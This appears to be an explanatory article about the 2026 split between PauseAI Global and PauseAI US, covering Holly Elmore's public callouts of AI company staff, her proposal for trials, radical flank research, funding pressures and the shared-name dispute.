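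Several critics found it absurd that PauseAI Global condemns actions but not character, since people's actions are the best evidence of their character. Voters also have to decide whether they can trust a company's leaders to keep a promise, which is partly a question of character. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that organisations should comment only on conduct they can verify and leave judgements of people to individuals. This would allow most of what PauseAI Global wants to say, but not Elmore's judgements of people, because she makes them on behalf of her organisation.

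### The argument for trials

*Holly's basilisk* begins with a "warning shot", an AI disaster severe enough to bring about a pause but small enough for humanity to survive. Elmore expects the public to want those responsible punished, perhaps at "the Berkeley trials". The defendants would say that no law had forbidden their work. She answers that the Nazis tried at Nuremberg said the same, and that the Allies still convicted them of crimes against humanity, a charge nobody had faced before. The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that tortures people who did not help create it. Elmore thinks AI workers fear missing out on the rewards of superintelligence and never consider what might happen to them if the world stops it.

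She was more cautious when Shapira pressed her. She rejected vigilante justice, said she was not advocating executions, and imagined an international court. She thought prison would be just for people who knowingly imposed a risk they admitted to, but that the authorities might waive it in exchange for help in making AI safe. She had no particular law to propose. She wanted employees to picture such a future and leave while they could. Shapira thought it would be better to outlaw the work first and punish only those who continued.

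The obvious legal objection to Elmore's Nuremberg comparison is that it depends on creating a new crime, and the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after the act. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended trials on different grounds. He argued that reckless endangerment is already a crime, that courts exist so that people do not resort to violence, and that everyone should accept an acquittal. His proposal differs from Elmore's because it relies on an existing crime, so it avoids retroactive law.

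Trials could also make a pause harder to achieve. A researcher who expects to be prosecuted after a pause has a strong reason to oppose one and to keep quiet about dangers she has seen at work. Campaigners need these researchers to act as whistleblowers and to produce safety research that campaigners can show to politicians. Elmore's offer of leniency for those who cooperate would help only if employees believed it in advance, and nobody can promise it yet.

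### Deterring recruits and losing allies

A more practical argument for condemning AI companies is that it makes them less attractive places to work. Frontier AI companies compete for a small number of talented people, many of whom care what their friends think. If joining Anthropic meant losing some of those friends, a few might go elsewhere. Elmore thinks that when Anthropic hired the philosopher Carlsmith, it benefited from his good reputation as well as his work, because that reputation reassured colleagues who had doubts about working there.

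Stigma against working at AI companies would probably deter the most conscientious recruits first. The companies might then carry on with fewer employees inclined to object, which could leave everyone less safe. Elmore would answer that such people accomplish nothing inside the companies anyway. Neither side has measured how many recruits stay away or what those who join achieve.

Callouts are also supposed to bring in volunteers and donors, and they may do so among people already disillusioned with effective altruism, but organisers can recruit without callouts. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the British chapter's protests roughly doubled every seven months, although public worry about AI was also growing and may explain much of the increase.

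Accuracy is a harder problem for Elmore. When she said that a new OpenAI employee had really wanted a job at Anthropic, Shapira pointed out that she could not know that. She replied that she was willing to speculate more than debaters normally allow. She also says Anthropic shares the blame for an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Iran in February 2026. She told Shapira that Claude had selected the target, then added that people might never know exactly what happened. Amodei has said he does not know what role Claude had, if any, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

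Kasten, who works on AI safety himself, says that Elmore compared him to a defender of slavery. The comparison comes from her wider written argument that most effective altruists would not have been abolitionists, because they prefer to improve a harmful institution from within. She was responding to a post of his that seemed friendly to AI companies. Kasten says the post was a joke and that he had merely attended a conference where dozens of other forum members were present. One reader thought Elmore had taken the post in its most natural sense. Either way, she lost the goodwill of someone who was already working on her side of the issue.

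People can share Elmore's alarm without sharing her tone. By Elmore's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, compared her callouts of employees to executing prisoners of war. She replied that they were not her prisoners and were still building AI. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Yudkowsky's co-author, Nate Soares, accuses many people in AI safety of cowardice and urges them to speak bluntly to politicians about the danger, which they can do without condemning anybody.

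### The radical flank effect and a shared name

Shapira also argues that Elmore's callouts move the Overton window for other critics of the companies. PauseAI US expects its demand for a pause to have a similar effect on legislation. Researchers call it a positive radical flank effect when a movement's more confrontational wing increases support for its moderate wing. The effect can also be negative, if the confrontational wing discredits the whole movement.

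*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group that was radical in some versions and moderate in others. Support for the moderate group rose when the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by contrast and identified with them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

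Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had already tested the effect of such tactics in six experiments, reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). They described protests to participants and varied how extreme the protesters' actions were. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property, and in five of the experiments they also became less favourable to its cause.

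Neither study tested anything much like Elmore's callouts. PauseAI US obeys the law and asks for the same treaty as PauseAI Global, so it is radical mainly in how its leader talks about people. Harsh words might produce a weaker contrast than breaking windows would, or none. One sceptic noted that abrasive moral condemnation does not seem to have worked very well for animal advocates, who have tried it for much longer.

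The shared name is a further difficulty, because a contrast helps the moderates only if people can tell the two groups apart. Two LessWrong readers said they had not. One had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed that PauseAI as a whole endorsed Elmore's approach. The other had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of what PauseAI US did. These are only two accounts, but PauseAI Global had encouraged the confusion on its own website.

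Da Rui and Fournes do see a use for a radical wing. They borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, in which movements need rebels, reformers, ordinary citizens and "change agents" who organise those citizens. PauseAI Global wants to be a change agent, and they fear it would lose credibility if people mistook it for a rebel. Another LessWrong reader suggested that a funder could pay for both roles on condition that Elmore gave up the PauseAI name and started an organisation with a more combative name.

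## PauseAI Global disendorses PauseAI US's leadership, 2026

The break grew out of a fundraising appeal that da Rui and Fournes published in June 2026, when PauseAI Global had enough money to last until October. They wrote that with about $1 million a year it could hire a policy director and a fundraiser and build chapters in Asia, and that with about $3.5 million it could run paid campaigns and give national chapters roughly ten times as much.

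Da Rui and Fournes said in one sentence near the top of their post that PauseAI US was a distinct organisation and that the post was not about it. Several readers wanted to know more before donating.

### Kasten's objection

Kasten replied that nobody could evaluate PauseAI Global without looking at what its "US branch" had done, and that an organisation asking for money should be more candid. He said he had asked both organisations several times to speak out against Elmore's attacks on him and others, and that both had refused. He said he would not donate to PauseAI Global while it shared a name with Elmore's organisation and left out their early ties. He repeated the objection on the EA Forum, where da Rui and Fournes had posted the appeal with the same one-sentence note.

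He was less absolute about PauseAI US. He would not fund it himself while Elmore was there, but he had recently told other people that donating to it made sense if they shared its priorities. He thought Elmore's colleagues were decent people in a bad situation.

A reader then wondered about giving to PauseAI US instead, partly because it was an American charity and most of their donation money could go only to charities. In the same discussion, Cuba, the PauseAI US fundraiser, offered to talk to an interested donor. Another commenter mocked the fact that PauseAI US was raising money underneath PauseAI Global's appeal. This exchange took place within days or weeks of Da Rui and Fournes writing that the two organisations were distinct.

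A second reader asked Fournes why PauseAI US was a separate organisation. One of his colleagues replied that Fournes knew the history best and would answer when he returned from leave, because the subject was delicate for some people. By 22 September, Fournes had answered other questions under the appeal, about strategy and money, but had not explained in his public comments how the two organisations began.

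### What PauseAI Global withdrew

Around the end of August 2026, Fournes emailed PauseAI Global's supporters that "PauseAI officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". One of them posted the text on LessWrong. His first reason was that attacks on people's character went against PauseAI Global's commitment to nonviolence, both in principle and in their results. He also thought the AI safety community was beginning to change its mind about a pause and would support one if campaigners made it easy to do so. Finally, he did not believe that anyone could build a broad, lasting movement on "personal drama and shaming". He still considered it acceptable to point out harmful actions.

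PauseAI Global withdrew its support only from the people running PauseAI US, which in practice meant Elmore. It did not condemn the organisation's volunteers or its demand for a treaty. The word "current" also left room for a reconciliation under a different leader, which only the board of PauseAI US could bring about.

Fournes told American supporters that PauseAI Global looked forward to building more with them. But he does not seem to have announced an American chapter or told them whether to leave the local groups that PauseAI US had founded.

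He also included very little of what Elmore had said. One reader noticed this and supplied a quotation from her that the reader found persuasive. The omission made the email less personal, but supporters who did not follow Elmore online had to take the charge largely on trust.

### Character attacks and nonviolence

Many people who agreed that PauseAI Global should cut ties disliked the reason it gave. Oliver Habryka said it made no sense to treat criticism of someone's character as a breach of nonviolence. The email sharply lowered his opinion of PauseAI Global.

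PauseAI Global had been using a broad idea of nonviolence for some months. In its April statement on the attack on Altman's home, it condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Kasten describes Elmore's conduct towards him as harassment, so someone who accepted that description could object to the conduct under the April statement without claiming that every harsh judgement is violent. Fournes's rule was much broader. It covered attacks on character in general, so it would forbid even one sentence accurately calling an executive dishonest.

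The June appeal suggests another reason for the wording. In it, Da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI Global would publicly dissociate itself from anybody who advocated violence. For other kinds of drift, they planned to rely on the brand licence, which PauseAI US probably never had. Describing Elmore's behaviour as a breach of nonviolence brought it closer to a case the plan already covered. This is only an inference from the two texts, and Fournes may simply have believed what he wrote.

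A more sympathetic reader guessed that PauseAI Global objected to Elmore's whole manner but could not say so without a long list of examples, which would have looked petty. Supporters also expect an organisation to justify such a decision with a general principle, so, on this account, PauseAI Global chose one that roughly fit the problem but was too broad. This seems most likely, and it would explain why many readers accepted the decision but rejected the argument for it.

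Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among them, wrote that the split was not petty infighting and that, as far as he knew, PauseAI Global had legitimate reasons for it. Asked whether he endorsed the reasons in the email, he said he meant that he would be "frantic to sever ties" in PauseAI Global's position, not that he endorsed them paragraph by paragraph.

Readers also argued about Fournes's warning against "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". Habryka took this to mean the AI companies and could not see why a popular movement would want them there, since he thought their employees should have no more say over the future than anyone else. Another reader, who had met Fournes a few times, doubted that he meant a negotiation or people like Altman. The rest of the email supports the second reader, because the people Fournes hoped to win over were in the AI safety community. Many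 of them have friends at Anthropic, and Elmore had been telling them to give those friends up.

### Whether funders forced the break

Habryka suspected that money was behind the odd argument. He said the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which funds a good deal of work on existential risk, had blocked all grants to PauseAI. By his account, the fund had ruled out all advocacy, as well as anything resembling a call for violence, defined so broadly that it included jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. He said SFF had more or less told PauseAI Global that this was why it could not get a grant. He thought the refusal had made PauseAI Global paranoid about upsetting large funders and their political allies, who were angry in large part because of PauseAI US.

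SFF does not appear to have commented, so this remains Habryka's account. In November 2024, PauseAI US (2024) had already told donors that it had received nothing in SFF's main round, after several smaller "speculation grants", and had enough money only until the end of the year. Elmore wrote that the decision had surprised her. The decision came well over a year before her essay about trials and her "call-out phase", so neither can explain it.

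Habryka's account also gives PauseAI Global less of a motive to disendorse Elmore than it first seems to. If SFF refused to fund any advocacy, disendorsing her would not have made PauseAI Global eligible. It could have helped only with the rule about violence, or with other funders.

The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI Global's largest funder, is a more important case. It had published its $200,000 grant to PauseAI US only about three months before the email, and it is unlikely to have given Elmore's organisation that money if it wanted nothing to do with her. It could have changed its mind over the summer, but nothing public suggests that it did.

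PauseAI Global had good reason to worry about its reputation. Under the June appeal, the commenter from CeSIA had pointed out that the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and wondered whether people agreed with a pause but did not want to be associated with PauseAI. Fournes attributed most of the difference to the institute's reach, since it had spent $17 million in 2024. He conceded that figures such as Yoshua Bengio kept some distance from PauseAI's campaigning to protect a middle-ground position, and said a good reputation was very important.

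Kasten had meanwhile said in public that the shared name was one of his reasons for not donating. PauseAI Global was months from running out of money and must have expected other donors to feel the same. Financial pressure probably affected when it acted, but it had already published its case against personal attacks in the spring, before it made the appeal.

### The case for Elmore

Neither Elmore nor PauseAI US has published a clearly dated reply to the email. During the discussion, a LessWrong reader linked to an essay on Elmore's Substack. Its title alludes to the feuding rebel groups in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, but Elmore may have written it before the break.

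Elmore's organisation had already defended her that summer, in answer to Kasten. Cuba said that people who join AI companies otherwise hear only praise online, and that some scepticism was good for them. He agreed with Elmore that taking such a job was wrong, and said this also applied to sales and design staff, who could easily work elsewhere. Kasten asked whether he was also defending her attacks on particular people, including Mowshowitz and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, and whether he spoke for PauseAI US. Another commenter accused Cuba of avoiding the complaint, which was about how Elmore treated people, not whether she could criticise their choice of employer.

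Some readers who disliked Elmore's manner still thought PauseAI Global had made a mistake. One objected to pushing out a nonviolent campaigner for being harsh. This reader argued that if AI caused mass unemployment or an industrial disaster, most Americans would find Elmore's posts level-headed, and PauseAI Global would look naive for having ruled out criticism of anyone's character. Whether the decision was a mistake depends on whose support the movement needs most. Angry voters might well prefer Elmore after a disaster, but in August 2026 PauseAI Global was trying to win over AI safety researchers and their funders.

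Other readers were relieved. One hoped the two organisations would get along better apart, reasoning that organisations that look alike get into more trouble as they grow. Another expected PauseAI US to lose its remaining donors and close. There is no sign that this has happened, but PauseAI US has three employees and a small budget, so losing even a few donors could force it to close.

### One name, two organisations

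On the morning the email arrived, a volunteer wrote on LessWrong that they had applied to PauseAI US to start a local group, thinking they were joining PauseAI Global, for which they had already volunteered. More than a month after applying, they had heard nothing, and they now did not know whether to wait for PauseAI US, try to start an American chapter of PauseAI Global, or do something else. In the meantime they organised a coffee meetup for people worried about existential risk.

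Fournes thanked a volunteer called nem, apparently the same person, for stepping up and promised to get back to them as soon as possible. His reply suggests that PauseAI Global had no arrangement ready for Americans who wanted to join after the disendorsement.

If somebody who had worked for one organisation could apply to the other by mistake, outsiders were unlikely to tell them apart. A statement to supporters would do little to prevent more coverage like Goldman's in April, which did not clearly distinguish the two. Even an informed reader could mistake a dispute between "PauseAI" and "PauseAI US" for a head office quarrelling with its American branch, and some readers did call it infighting.

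PauseAI Global could now show the email to doubtful donors as evidence that it had rejected Elmore's approach, which is roughly what Kasten had been asking for. But he had also asked for a different name and a fuller history, which the email did not provide.

Yudkowsky said that he would probably change the name if he were in PauseAI Global's place. One reader worried that this would reward PauseAI US for what PauseAI Global considered bad behaviour by leaving it with the name, but admitted that an organisation can change only what it controls. The change would mostly burden the national chapters, because more than fifteen groups used the PauseAI name and their websites, leaflets and licences all depended on it. Renaming PauseAI US instead would cause less disruption internationally, but its groups in 25 states would have to change their names, and Elmore had no obvious reason to agree unless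 a funder paid for it.

PauseAI Global might have tried to force Elmore to give up the name. Neither organisation appears to have registered it as a trademark, but using a name in the United States can create rights to it there. Use abroad generally does not count, so Meindertsma's earlier start in Utrecht would not settle the matter. PauseAI Global could argue that Elmore had used the name with its permission, which it could end. Her lawyers could answer that it had never supervised how she used the name and had advertised her organisation on its own website for years. American courts sometimes hold that an owner who licenses a name without controlling its use has given up the right to it. PauseAI Global's case therefore looks weak, and a lawsuit would have cost money it did not have.

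### From September to December

In September, Fournes published a call to action titled *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*. Public interest in AI safety had surged, and he thought campaigners had days rather than months to use it. He asked people who worked in AI safety to put everything else aside and contact politicians and journalists. In Britain, he wanted Andy Burnham to announce a summit on a pause treaty. For the United States, he suggested that Donald Trump negotiate such a treaty with Xi Jinping, and said Trump might get a Nobel Peace Prize for it.

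He advised readers to approach legislators through an existing organisation, and admitted that his own was short of capacity. This advice was awkward in the United States, where he had just disendorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, the organisation training volunteers to lobby Congress under the PauseAI name. Americans could go to other groups, such as ControlAI, which also lobbied American policymakers. But PauseAI Global had no chapter to organise American voters, even though its most important demand was addressed to the US government.

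Nothing published by early December shows that either organisation had changed its name, that Elmore had stepped down, or that PauseAI Global had opened an American chapter. There is also no record of joint work after the email. PauseAI's website still listed PauseAI US in February, and it is unclear whether or when PauseAI removed the listing.

It is also unclear how PauseAI Global got through the autumn. Fournes had said under the June appeal that a new donation should keep it going for two more months, which would have moved the deadline from October to December. At the survival budget of $300,000 a year, two months would cost about $50,000. If the money ran out, he planned to rely on volunteers again, as PauseAI had before it hired him. He was still campaigning as chief executive on 22 September.

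Other groups had the same difficulty. In a 25 November roundup of such groups, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote that grassroots campaigning was perhaps the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates, who had founded the campaign group Humans in Control, thought new money was needed within weeks and warned that a constant shortage of money makes organisations too cautious to act.
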